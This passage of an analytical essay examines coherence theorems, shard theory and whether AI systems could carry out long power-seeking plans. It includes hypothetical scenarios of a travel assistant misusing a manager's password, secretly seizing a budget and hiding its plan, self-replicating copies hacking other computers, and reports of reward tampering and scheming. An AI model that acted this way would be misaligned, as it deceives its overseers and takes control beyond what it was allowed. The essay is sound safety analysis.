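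However, its preferences never force it to do this. Thornley suggests that such an agent could follow a rule of never choosing something it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After passing up the egg, it would take the album. He argues that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if it knows what offers are coming, can look ahead, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose it gives up X to reach a choice between Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because it likes Y less than X. Following the rule would go against its preferences only if it liked Z less than Y. But then it would like both less than X, and an agent that looked ahead would not have given up X for a choice between them.

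Gustafsson answers that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, so having turned down an egg earlier cannot make it irrational to choose the egg minus a dollar now. Thornley replies that this is a claim about what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI needs a prediction that advanced agents will ignore the options they have turned down. Agents have an obvious reason not to ignore those options, since remembering them protects against exploitation.

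Thornley's rule does not prevent every loss. Suppose an agent holds the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. Thornley uses this case against an alternative rule from the researcher John Wentworth, under which an agent swaps only for something it strictly prefers. Wentworth's agent would refuse the album and miss the extra dollar. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule might refuse it too, because it hasn't yet turned anything down. To be sure of avoiding the loss, the agent would have to compare whole plans, choose one that no other plan beats, and stick to it. That requires execution coherence but not a complete ranking of eggs and albums.

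One reader who commented on Thornley's post objected to its title, because the theorems are real and do bear on coherence. The reader added that hardly anybody believes every advanced AI must fit expected utility theory perfectly, and that a very powerful AI could fit it everywhere except in a few cases that never matter. Thornley replied that he was attacking a weaker claim, that every agent that is not an expected utility maximiser will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. An agent with gaps in its preferences and a suitable decision rule is a counterexample to that claim, even if nobody ever builds one.

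The same reader asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. Another reader suggested three: a system that would need too much computation to produce a complete ranking, one that has learned human values along with their gaps, and one that does nothing in unfamiliar situations. These are hypothetical too, but the first has a practical basis, because scoring every possible outcome consistently takes effort and an agent may do better overall by leaving some unscored.

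I think many readers would find Charlie Steiner's objection the hardest to dismiss. An agent that follows Thornley's rule has gaps in its preferences and remembers what it has turned down. Each choice limits its later ones, so after enough choices it might look to an observer like an agent with complete preferences. Another commenter, Lucius, added that decision theory concerns only outward behaviour, so the agent's internal gaps make no difference. A third commenter replied to Steiner that a few choices along one path do not show that the agent values the egg and the album equally. Thornley called Steiner's points great and said he was still working out his view of such worries.

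Steiner's point applies more strongly to an agent that keeps meeting the same options than to one that keeps meeting new ones. But even when the options repeat, how the agent's preferences become complete depends on which options it happened to consider first, so their completeness gives an outside observer little help in predicting what the agent will want.

### Any behaviour maximises something

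In 2018, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued that even if capable agents do end up with preferences that fit a utility function, this would tell us very little about whether they pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument from the premises that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

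The first premise is easy to prove if utilities can attach to whole histories. For any system, we can list what it would do after each possible sequence of events, then define a utility function that gives one point whenever it does what is listed and zero otherwise. The system always gets the highest possible score. This works for a robot that only twitches, and it also works for the assistant that paid the dealer £3, whose purchases maximize a utility function that ranks the history in which it buys B, then A, then C above all others.

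We can call the assistant's behaviour a mistake only if we assume that it cares about which ticket it holds and how much money it has left. Thornley makes a similar point about an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. We can expect a more capable version to stop if it cares about flavours, but an agent that cares about the sequence of trades has no reason to stop.

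This is a problem for using money pumps to answer the objection to Carlsmith. If an agent's preferences can be about anything, every agent is coherent, so coherence implies nothing about whether an agent will seek power. If the preferences have to be about results such as tickets and money, the argument has some content, but only by assuming that the agent is outcome-directed.

Shah's argument shows that coherence theorems alone can't prove AI will be goal-directed, but it does not make goal-directed AI unlikely. He accepts that people may build goal-directed systems for other reasons, and he expects a system with an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because the function would have to be fairly simple. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls his argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence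 and goal-directedness. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, but suggests that systems will probably become more goal-directed as they become more coherent. This is a reasonable guess about the systems people are likely to build, since few of them will care about buying tickets in a particular order. But it depends on facts about training and demand, which don't follow from the theorems.

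### How strong is the pressure?

Step 2 of the money-pump argument is a prediction that advanced agents will avoid dominated strategies. Adam Bales asks whether they will in the title of his paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which he and his colleagues cite among the replies to the coherence argument.

An agent with a flaw in its preferences loses nothing until it meets a situation that exposes the flaw. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that there is some pressure towards coherence, but she notes that the situations in which incoherent agents do worse "may not arise".

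Suppose the circular travel assistant makes 10,000 bookings a year, and one seller in a thousand happens to offer the three swaps in the right order. The assistant loses £30 a year, and the company is unlikely to retrain it over that amount. The company could stop the loss by allowing only one change per booking. The assistant would then buy at most one swap, which it regards as an improvement, and its preferences would stay circular. The pressure to become coherent would be much greater if the assistant traded with millions of strangers, because one of them would find the trick and tell the others. So we might expect a trading system to be coherent about prices, and much less coherence in parts of a system's behaviour that nobody can profit from exploiting.

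The grid system shows why this matters for the risk argument. If it lets the engineers take back the controls, town A gets seven hours of power instead of twelve. If maximising those hours is its only objective, it has pursued a dominated strategy, even though no dealer took advantage of it. Step 2 implies that a capable system would notice this and lock the engineers out. But its developers would never penalise it for failing to do so, and would be alarmed if it did. Training removes the kinds of incoherence that cause problems for developers, and a failure to seize power causes them none. A defender of Step 2 has to argue that a system that learns to spot better options elsewhere will start to spot this one as well.

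An agent might also try to repair its own inconsistencies, but Grace points out in her 2022 essay that this may not work. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. It still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, and is still indifferent between bananas and oranges, so it is as incoherent as before. Grace guesses that failed repairs like this are rarer than successful ones, but says she does not know. She also notes that this kind of pressure can only act on an agent that has some tendency to examine and change itself.

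### Training on long tasks

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made a practical argument for coherence that does not depend on dealers or axioms. He argues that the ability to carry out long tasks goes together with wanting things, in the sense of steering back towards a target when something gets in the way.

Suppose a company asks the travel assistant to organise a large conference over three months. A hotel cancels, some visas arrive late, and the budget shrinks. An assistant that minimises cost one week and maximises comfort the next will undo its own work. If an assistant has to complete 200 steps and has a 1 per cent chance at each step of losing track of the aim for good, it will finish about 13 per cent of the time. With a 0.1 per cent chance, it will finish about 82 per cent of the time. Training that rewards only finished conferences would therefore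 strongly favour assistants that keep to the aim.

This also gives defenders a reply to Shah. Training usually scores a system on its results, and a system that spends its resources going round in circles gets worse results. So training would tend to eliminate a preference for going round in circles, even though a system could in principle value that for its own sake.

If the argument succeeds, it shows that the system needs execution coherence, constancy throughout the task, and some outcome-direction, since it has to find new ways to the result when the old ones fail. This is closer to what Carlsmith needs than preference coherence is. But the argument gives no reason to expect the assistant to want the same things in its next job. It doesn't require complete preferences either, since an assistant can organise a conference without being able to rank every pair of speakers. And the consistency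 need not come from the model's own motives. If another program keeps the list of aims and checks each step against it, a less consistent model might finish organising the conference, and the combined system, rather than the model, would have execution coherence.

Humans and other animals are the most obvious test case, because evolution has selected them for success over whole lifetimes. In the LessWrong post *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), DragonGod argues that they are evidence against strong coherence, which means having unchanging final goals or, more formally, maximising the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. Evolution selected mammals only for passing on their genes, yet they developed fear, playfulness, friendship and love, and they seem to value the objects of these feelings for their own sake. DragonGod also asks defenders of strong coherence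 to show real systems becoming more coherent with longer training, but describes the post's claims as low-confidence speculation.

Mammals are good evidence that selection for a single result need not produce an agent with a single goal. They are not evidence against the weaker kind of coherence that long tasks require, since people with many conflicting values still build cathedrals and run wars. In the discussion, a defender of strong coherence argued that evolution adapted animals to their local environments, and that humans are the first species able to build something more coherent than itself.

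Another commenter saw little reason to expect a model trained to predict all sorts of text to acquire a narrow goal, because its training objective is extremely broad. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results, uses a much narrower signal, and the commenter expected it to produce sharper goals. But the commenter doubted that sharper goals would necessarily make a system better at avoiding conflict between its own actions. If that is right, training could make an AI more outcome-directed without giving it much more execution coherence.

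### Reflection and self-modification

A system that can think about its own values may try to make them more systematic. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that values tend to change this way as an agent comes to see several narrow values as cases of a broader one. Suppose the travel assistant has learned separately to choose cheap trains, cheap hotels and cheap taxis. It might come to represent all three as "keep costs down", which would also cover things that training never did, such as renegotiating the company's rent.

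This process would produce constancy across situations, because one value would govern cases that separate habits used to govern. It would also remove some conflicts between preferences. Whether it produces outcome-direction depends on what the agent started with. For example, an assistant that has learned to get approval for flights, hotels and taxis could generalise to "never spend money without approval". It would then be more systematic but still have no particular use for power.

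It is also unclear why an agent would choose to make its values coherent. In an essay about ethics, Carlsmith describes how people who reflect on their values look for contradictions and tensions among their responses to the world, and revise them into a more harmonious whole. He notes that this usually makes sense against a background assumption that intuitions are imperfect evidence of true moral principles, and that those principles are consistent. An agent without that assumption could notice that its values fit no simple principle and decide to leave them as they are. It would still have practical reasons to resolve conflicts that kept spoiling its plans.

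One reply to DragonGod describes where this might lead. Agents will tend to resolve explicit conflicts among the things they care about most, but they will not want to become utility maximisers across the board, because that would mean changing themselves in ways their present preferences oppose. DragonGod puts the question to a defender of strong coherence by asking whether he or she would take a pill that turned the taker into a maximiser of one simple utility function. Most people would presumably refuse, since they would lose much of what they now care about. (Shard theorists have a more detailed account of why reflection might preserve an agent's many values.)

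But an agent that declines to become a maximiser may still build one. People, for example, have mixed and changeable values and are trying to build advanced AI. DragonGod replies that people don't know how to design a capable maximiser and can only find intelligent systems through search processes such as training, which do not produce maximisers. The opposing argument is that such a design is possible, because a designer can take any capable mind and add a loop that has it propose plans, scores them against a fixed goal and executes the best one. This might be inefficient at first, and the commenter who suggested it considers it a very bad idea for most goals. If it works, coherent AI could appear even though neither training nor reflection makes systems coherent by default. But somebody would have to choose to build it, so this route gives no reason to expect coherence in the AI systems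 that companies build because planning is useful.

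## What if learned values are habits triggered by context?

A travel assistant that saves money on Monday and spends freely on Thursday may have learned different habits in different settings, rather than having a flaw that more training would remove. In 2022, Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley (CHAI), developed this idea into a general account of values called shard theory. They first offered it as an account of human values, and they apply it to AI because they think brains and neural networks learn in similar ways. If they are right, training gives an AI many smaller influences on its behavior rather than one goal that its designers got right or wrong, and the situation determines which influences matter.

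### How reward builds a shard

CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates the mechanism with a friend's smile.

1. Someone decides to spend the evening with a friend and tells a joke. The friend smiles, which activates the reward centre in the person's brain.
2. The brain's learning process picks out the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to visit the friend and the decision to tell the joke. Researchers call this credit assignment.
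3. The process strengthens those thoughts and generalises them, so that they become more likely to occur in similar situations.
4. After many such events, the person has a "friendship shard". It influences decisions when friends are nearby or in mind, and has little effect while the person fills in a tax return.

The third step explains why the influence depends on context. Credit assignment can only strengthen thoughts that occurred, and those thoughts were responses to a particular kind of situation. Reinforcement learning similarly strengthens the computations in a neural network that produced a rewarded action.

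Most decisions involve several shards. Pope and Turner describe a child who has learned to like juice. At first, the child may only grab a pouch within reach. Later, when the child has a better model of the world, the juice shard makes the child more likely to choose any plan the child predicts will lead to juice, and perhaps less likely to choose plans that won't. Pope and Turner call this "bidding" for plans. Each active shard makes some plans more likely and others less likely, and their combined effect determines the decision.

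A shard that only moves a child's hand towards a visible juice pouch does not plan. But if the shard leads the child to choose plans for their predicted results, the child is an agentic planner in Carlsmith's sense. Shard theory therefore conflicts with the assumption that goals stay constant across contexts, not with his definition.

### Two shards in a new situation

Suppose training rewarded the travel assistant in two settings. The accounts department sent it routine bookings in a spreadsheet and rewarded low prices. Stranded travellers wrote to it in a chat window and rewarded it for getting them to their destinations. The assistant now has a cost shard and an arrival shard.

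One evening, an airline cancels a flight to a meeting the next morning. The assistant can book a free seat for the next afternoon, which misses the meeting, an overnight coach for £90, which arrives just in time, or the last flight out for £450. The table gives each shard's bid on a scale from 0 to 10. The arrival shard counts three times as much as the cost shard in a chat, and a third as much in a spreadsheet. The last column is for a maximiser that always gives both considerations a weight of two. These numbers are invented, because the theory does not specify any.

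| Option | Cost shard's bid | Arrival shard's bid | Total in a chat | Total in a spreadsheet | Total with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free seat tomorrow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Overnight coach | 7 | 6 | 25 | 27 | 26 |
| Last flight tonight | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The maximiser books the coach in both cases. The assistant with shards buys the £450 flight if the cancellation appears in the chat window, but lets the traveller miss the meeting if the cancellation appears in a spreadsheet. To test shard theory, a researcher has to change the setting without changing what the system knows about the results of its choices, because a maximiser could reasonably treat a panicked message as evidence that the meeting is important.

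Suppose the flight needs the manager's approval, the manager is asleep, and the assistant has come across the manager's password. In the chat, the arrival shard favours using it, provided that the shard responds to predicted results and not just to familiar steps. Training may also have produced a shard against using other people's passwords, but that shard depends on context too. If training reinforced it only when strangers asked for passwords, it may have little influence during a late-night cancellation. Shard theory therefore gives no general reassurance about power-seeking, because the same dependence on context that can limit where a harmful objective operates can also keep an inhibition from operating where designers need it.

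### Reward as a cause and not a goal

Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward, and some writers on AI risk concluded that a sufficiently capable system would pursue reward for its own sake. Turner disagreed in 2022, arguing that reward will not be the main thing trained agents value and that a reward function does not express how good different outcomes are. He sees reward as a signal that changes the network, and thinks designers should ask what it strengthens.

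Turner's example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a trainer presses a button to reward it. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing beforehand, such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the camera image, grab it". Later, the robot learns that the button controls these updates. Turner sees no reason for it to start pressing the button. Thoughts about the button did not lead to its earlier rewards, so training has not strengthened them. Pressing the button would also train the robot to care about buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

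Proofs that some reinforcement learning methods converge on the policy with the most reward could be raised as an objection, but Turner replies that they rely on conditions that fail in real life. If they applied to people, anyone for whom a drug would be extremely rewarding would end up travelling across the world to take it. Real agents do not try every action, partly because some would kill them. He limits his argument to methods that adjust a network directly according to the rewards its actions earned, without having it search for rewarding plans as it acts.

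By 2025, Turner had withdrawn part of the argument. Developers now usually apply reinforcement learning to a language model already trained on a great deal of text about reward. Thoughts about getting a high reward can therefore occur early in reinforcement learning, which can then strengthen them. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce systems that prefer reward to finishing their tasks.

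Turner distinguishes reward-seeking from a more common kind of cheating, in which a model writes code that returns the answers a test expects. Such a model need not care about the reward signal. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gradually nudged Claude, the company's language model, towards changing its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence against a strong default tendency to tamper with reward, but weaker evidence about whether models choose actions for the sake of reward while leaving the reward function alone. Turner concedes that nobody knows how to test for this reliably, because different motives can produce the same behaviour.

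Even if Turner is right, capable planners may still have objectives their designers did not intend, as Carlsmith's third premise says. If reward is not the AI's objective, designers cannot learn the objective by reading the reward function. Pope also remarked that the AI with the button would probably want to control the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it would reject. He classed this as convergent power-seeking. But the robot would have this motive only if its rubbish-clearing shard is both active when the robot thinks about its training and concerned with rubbish the robot will meet in the future.

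### Fixed goals as the wrong frame

In *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, DragonGod extends this view from reinforcement learning to any process that selects systems for their performance. DragonGod argues that such a process produces systems that carry out computations that were associated with good performance in the past, so permanent final goals are the wrong frame for thinking about intelligent systems, including animals and future AI. DragonGod quotes Turner's suggestion that utility is a measuring stick, useful when an agent has to keep its separate values from wasting resources that would serve all of them. Someone who likes both dogs and diamonds can use it to plan a budget without acquiring a single utility function that covers every situation.

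DragonGod concludes that theorists need to rethink instrumental convergence. The same would apply to deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its designers' goals until it can safely pursue its own. DragonGod thinks an AI would need an extremely coherent goal to protect it from change in this way.

A commenter answered that the two pictures are compatible. In the commenter's view, people will probably build goal-directed agents, and in agents that learn, goal-directedness takes the form of shards. Such an agent becomes more coherent as its shards stop interfering with one another. DragonGod doubted that one word should cover both contextual habits and the maximisation of a simple utility function, because they lead to very different predictions, especially in extreme cases.

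This is a fair warning about the extreme cases. An agent with a permanent goal has a reason to protect that goal and to devote more and more resources to it, while an agent whose objectives change with the situation may not. But Carlsmith's prediction about power concerns only the objectives a system has at the time, and these may come from a single active shard.

### A mouse with two goals

Turner later supervised a test of some of these ideas on a program that looks for cheese in a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a neural network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right of a randomly generated maze, so going to the cheese and going to the top right earned the same reward. In the tests, the cheese could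 be anywhere.

Sometimes the network went to the cheese, sometimes to the corner, and in some mazes to neither. To find out whether the choice followed a pattern, the researchers collected 5,239 mazes with a fork where the path to the cheese split from the path to the corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right in 82.4 per cent of cases, which is a little over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". It used three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese along the path, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line.

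The best evidence for shard theory is that the straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the network's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. An agent simply trying to reach the cheese quickly would respond to the number of steps and ignore how close the cheese was through the walls. Turner had used shard theory to propose looking for this effect before the project began. The other two distances are less informative, because a system with one fixed trade-off between cheese, corner and effort would also respond to them.

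The researchers also looked inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 channels, or grids of numbers, about halfway through it tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The swap changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The researchers could often send the network to a spot of their choosing by raising just one of the 32,768 values at that stage, though some spots were hard to reach this way.

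Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals that depend on context. Their evidence supports this for a small network whose training never separated the two goals, and so never pushed it to favor one. It is much weaker evidence about a large model that has encountered thousands of conflicts between its habits and learned which should take priority. The network also had no memory from one move to the next, so it could not have detected inconsistencies in its own behavior.

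*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes a later experiment in which an agent with a similar network had to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks in front of a gem. When the student removed the locks, so that the agent could go straight to the gem, it still took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. This is what we would expect if training had strengthened a habit of fetching keys that persisted when the keys were no longer needed.

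But the agent used the same channels for every target, and the strength of their activity indicated which target came next. When the student added a constant of 4.8 to the activity in one layer, the agent went to the green key 94 per cent of the time. If shards exist in such a network, they are patterns in how it uses shared parts, and a researcher may not be able to find and remove one separately. The student tested one environment and one small architecture, and took most of the results from a single stage of training.

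Neither program is a language model, but the maze work contributed to a technique for steering language models, in which researchers add a pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity to change what it writes. Designers can therefore influence such models without retraining them, but this does not show that a model's values depend on context in the way shard theory describes. A closer test would look for a feature of the setting that, like the straight-line distance in the maze, has no bearing on the results but still changes what the model tries to achieve.

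### Is the theory precise enough to test?

Some readers who find shard theory plausible complain that it is vague. One wrote that it seemed broadly correct but needed a definition that would allow specific predictions. This reader asked how many neurons make up a shard, whether that number changes, and whether neurons move between shards during training. Without answers, a defender can explain any inconsistency by proposing another shard.

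Turner replies that the theory does constrain what we should expect, and that one can't explain just any behaviour by saying that a shard caused it. The prediction about straight-line distance supports him, but another result from the same network supports the critics. In an earlier analysis, Turner and his colleagues expected the network to seek cheese less often at forks far from the corner, because those forks looked less like the places where it had found cheese in training. The data suggested the opposite. They said they were confused and that their simple statistical model was probably the cause. They may be right, but with a more exact theory they could have determined whether the statistics or the theory was at fault.

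Another reviewer thought that most of the theory's true claims were already known in neuroscience and that its new claims were usually confused. Some of its ideas do have close precedents. In one account of the lamprey, a primitive fish, separate brain regions send competing signals for actions such as fleeing or mating, and a structure called the striatum selects the strongest. This supports the idea of bidding, but not the claim that rewards create the bidders, since evolution may have given the lamprey its set of actions.

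### Does it depend on a disputed account of human learning?

In 2023, Pope told the AI safety research podcast AXRP that humans, like deep learning systems, learn mainly by reducing prediction errors and responding to reward. He said that the genome specifies the brain's structure at birth, but that this structure contains little information about behaviour. Shard theorists infer that genes cannot directly specify most values. For instance, a gene cannot attach fear to the idea of death if the brain has not yet learned that idea and could store it in many places.

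Critics point out that many attitudes, including political ones, are partly heritable. Shard theorists reply that genes can affect an outcome without containing a ready-made version of it. Mathematical ability is heritable too, though our ancestors probably gained little from it. Genes might affect how fast a brain region learns or how its cells connect at the start. This answers the objection but weakens the comparison with AI. If human values depend on many such inherited settings, an AI without them might develop quite different values from the same rewards.

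This matters more for Pope's hope of giving AI human-like values than for whether its values will depend on context. The maze network had context-dependent goals whether or not people acquire theirs the same way. One proponent of shard theory argues that the other side is the one relying on a weak analogy. People often reason that advanced AI will pursue goals because intelligent humans do. The proponent asks how we know that an AI's goals will link up across contexts, so that it reliably pursues something over time. An opponent responds that both sides generalise from humans or language models, which may be poor guides, and that neither has a proven theory of general intelligence.

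Accepting shard theory need not mean dismissing the risk. The proponent still put the chance of a huge catastrophe on the current course at 5 to 15 per cent. He expected dangerous agency to come from programs, built around AI models, that prompt the models to act as agents, not from a hidden goal inside the models.

### Would a reflective agent merge its shards?

Critics also complain that shard theorists focus on attacking the picture of a rational maximiser and neglect how rational agents could emerge from shards. Turner has said that he became stuck and burned out before he got beyond the basics. *Shard Theory*, an overview page on the forum LessWrong, begins to explain how rational agents could emerge by suggesting that shards in a large network could be intelligent enough for us to model them as negotiating with one another.

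The travel assistant shows where negotiation between shards might lead. Suppose it handles one cancellation in a chat, where it buys the flight, and another in a spreadsheet, where it chooses the free seat. These choices score 0 and 10 on the cost shard's scale and 10 and 0 on the arrival shard's, so each shard's total is 10. If the assistant booked the coach both times, the cost shard's total would be 14 and the arrival shard's 12. Both shards would do better under an agreement to take the coach, and an assistant that kept to this agreement would behave just like the maximiser with fixed weights.

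Such an agreement would produce constancy across the two settings, but it needs more than intelligence. The assistant has to think about spreadsheet cancellations while it is in a chat, care about how they turn out, and keep to the agreement when the context favours one shard, which is a matter of execution coherence. A system without memory between conversations would find it hard to make a lasting bargain, unless training established it by rewarding the coach in both settings.

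Shard theorists also reply that merging need not reduce an agent's values to one, since the agent judges any change to itself by the values it already has. In the example, the merged assistant still cares about both price and punctuality. It trades them off at a fixed rate, so an observer can describe it as maximising a utility function, even though nobody gave it a single simple goal.

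## Can such values carry a plan through to the end?

If the travel assistant's shards merged into a single, lasting trade-off between price and punctuality, it could keep to a plan for as long as the plan took. But if the shards never merged, a different value might dominate in each setting where the assistant worked. A serious attempt to gain power might take weeks or years and span many settings, so the assistant would need enough execution coherence to carry out its original plan in all of them.

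### How the plan could come apart

Suppose the arrival shard is active one evening in a chat with a stranded traveller, and the manager is slow to approve a flight. The assistant works out that travellers would get home more reliably if it controlled the travel budget and no manager could take that control away. This would take three months, and the assistant would have to collect examples of slow approvals, persuade the finance department to raise its spending limit, move the booking accounts to a login that only it holds, and hide the purpose of these steps from the manager.

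The next morning the assistant is back working on spreadsheets, where the arrival shard has much less influence. Perhaps nothing there prompts it to take the next step. The cost shard may even lead it to reverse the last step, for instance by asking the finance department for a lower limit to prevent overspending. If the manager asks why the login has changed, a shard for answering managers honestly may lead it to reveal the plan. The assistant might never have thought of the plan in the first place. Training reinforced the arrival shard for solving one traveller's problem at a time, so the shard may prompt it to search only for ways to help the traveller in the chat.

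Carrying out the plan would also change the assistant's situation. It learned its values while booking trips under supervision, and we can infer little from its training about which of them would be active once it controlled a budget that nobody could take back. The values that led it to start the plan may have little influence by the end. This makes the plan less likely to succeed, but it doesn't make the assistant safe, because it would control the budget and act on whatever values were active by then.

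*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay, argues more generally that two stories of AI takeover depend on "consequentialist planning". One story is about deceptive alignment, and the other is about an AI that learns to value reward and seizes control of its supply. A system that plans in this sense has the same preferences in every training episode, including preferences about outcomes beyond the current one, and it chooses its outputs because they best satisfy those preferences.

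The essay accepts that future AI will have goals in a looser sense, which, like Carlsmith's test for planning, depends on what helps an observer predict behaviour. If researchers train a rat to walk three steps to a lever and then put it six steps away, we expect it to walk six. Useful AI systems will likewise get round obstacles to reach a result. But there are two claims here that are easy to confuse:

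- In every episode, there is some outcome that the system pursues.
- There is some outcome that the system pursues in every episode.

The usefulness of planning supports only the first claim. An assistant might make sure that one user gets to a meeting next Thursday and investigate a scientific question for another. It would plan in both cases without pursuing a single outcome across them.

This is a good objection to the two stories, but it is weaker against long plans in general. The meeting next Thursday already falls after the conversation ends, and the essay's author expects AI systems to form goals like this. Suppose a company assigns an assistant to one project for a year, with the same instructions every day. The context that triggers its objective then lasts all year, so the assistant can follow a year-long plan without having the same goal in any other job. In the discussion under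 the essay, the author agrees that long enough training episodes would add to existential risk.

A system with a goal for next Thursday might also try to protect that goal from change. The essay replies that protecting a goal can be useful without being the best choice overall, which is similar to Thorstad's point about robbing a bank. If the travel assistant wants to get travellers home only as part of serving the company, it has little reason to lock out the company's managers. This reply works if the wish to serve the company is active whenever the assistant could protect its goal, but under shard theory that wish also depends on context.

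Unrelated motives can also draw an agent away from a plan. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with their family and to make a single paperclip. Taking over the world would let them check repeatedly that the paperclip exists, but it would take a month-long campaign away from home. Understandably, they would stay with their family and accept being slightly less sure about the paperclip. A longer plan requires an agent to give up more of the other things it values, so the result has to matter more to it.

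### How people with mixed motives finish things

People nevertheless complete very long projects. Someone with a 25-year mortgage will often want to spend the money on something else, but they keep paying because the bank collects the money automatically and could take the house if they stopped. Someone writing a dissertation loses interest for weeks, but has notes on what to do next and a supervisor who asks for chapters. These arrangements make it easier to carry on than to stop, without making people's values more consistent.

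An AI agent could use similar arrangements, and some would be easy to set up. While the arrival shard is active, the travel assistant could write the plan into a file that it reads every morning. It could also write a program that sends the next request to the finance department on a set date, whatever the assistant wants that day. But a plan to take control from a manager wouldn't get the help that banks and supervisors give to projects other people accept, and the assistant would have to hide its reminders from the people who maintain its files.

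A commenter on *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes a more extreme version. One of many running copies of an AI system receives a page of instructions with a typo that happens to make it want as many paperclips as possible. It breaks into other computers and starts more copies with the same page, adding a note about what it has done so far. The first copy would need to be good at hacking and to realise that its motive depends on the page. But none of the copies would have to care about paperclips in any other context, because the system keeps recreating the context that makes it care.

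Another commenter suggests controlling what passes from one job to the next. Developers could withhold the record of a system's earlier thinking, in which it may have set goals for itself, and give it short jobs with results they can check. This would make it much harder for a system to continue a plan of its own, but also harder to finish a long project that people want done.

Several values may also favor the same means. Control of the travel budget would serve the arrival shard by letting the assistant buy late flights, and the cost shard by letting it cancel expensive hotels and buy tickets in bulk. The assistant might then act for one reason in the chat and take the next step in the spreadsheets for another. This is instrumental convergence among the values of a single agent. The two shards would favor different ways of spending the money, but by then the manager would have lost control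 of it.

The commenter who told the paperclip story goes further and suggests that each of a system's goals is better served when another of its goals is in charge than when people are. This need not be true of the travel assistant. If the manager approves most late flights, the arrival shard is better served with the manager in charge than with a cost shard that never buys them. Inhibitions are also unlikely to be part of an alliance of goals against human control, since a bigger budget does nothing for a shard against using other people's passwords.

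In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. A cleanly goal-directed system represents its goal separately from the reasoning that works out how to achieve it, so the same reasoning could serve a different goal. In a messy system, a mix of habits, rules of thumb and partial goals pushes towards a result, and no single part could be called the goal. People are probably messy in this sense. Carlsmith argues that messy goal-directedness may be enough, and the examples above show how notes, commitments and shared means could keep a messy agent following its plan.

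*Two Tales of AI Takeover* points out, however, that Carlsmith's discussion of scheming concerns AI that makes explicit long-term calculations about how to get what it wants. Habit could keep an agent in a job for years without any such calculation. But a hidden plan for power seems to require the agent to work out the plan and choose it at least once. After that, the agent could rely on a written plan for much of what it does.

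### Lapses and corrections

The earlier estimate for organising a conference assumes that every lapse ruins the project, so an agent with a 1 per cent chance of lapsing at each of 200 steps finishes about 13 per cent of the time. If notes and reminders correct 95 per cent of lapses before they do any harm, the chance of a ruinous lapse at each step falls to 1 in 2,000, and the agent finishes about 90 per cent of the time, even though its motives are as changeable as before.

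| Share of lapses corrected | Chance of finishing 200 steps | Chance of finishing 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | About 2 in a billion |
| 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but the corrections do have to improve as the plan gets longer. To keep the same chance of finishing a plan with ten times as many steps, the agent has to cut the share of lapses it misses to a tenth.

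The calculation treats lapses as independent, which is doubtful for values that depend on context. The travel assistant might keep to its plan through a hundred steps in the chat and abandon it as soon as it opens a spreadsheet. If it also reads its notes only in the chat, it won't use them to return to the plan. Whether it finishes may then depend more on how often the context changes than on how many steps the plan has.

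It also assumes that the agent can correct any lapse. Someone organising a conference can usually fix a forgotten booking, but an assistant that has told the manager about a secret plan can't take it back. If one lapse in ten exposes the plan and the assistant corrects 95 per cent of the others, its chance of completing 200 steps falls from 90 to 75 per cent, and its chance of completing 2,000 falls from 37 to about 5 per cent. An agent with changeable motives could therefore be reliable in ordinary long projects but bad at long conspiracies.

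### Experiments on goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models keep to a goal over a long series of decisions. In *Technical Report*, they put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. At each step, representing three months, a model read news and messages and then bought or sold shares. Its standing instructions (the system prompt) told it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no share served both goals.

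The researchers scored goal drift by comparing each test with a run in which nothing pushed the model away from its goal. For example, if a model put 80 per cent of its budget into the right shares in that run and 60 per cent in the test, its drift score was 0.2.

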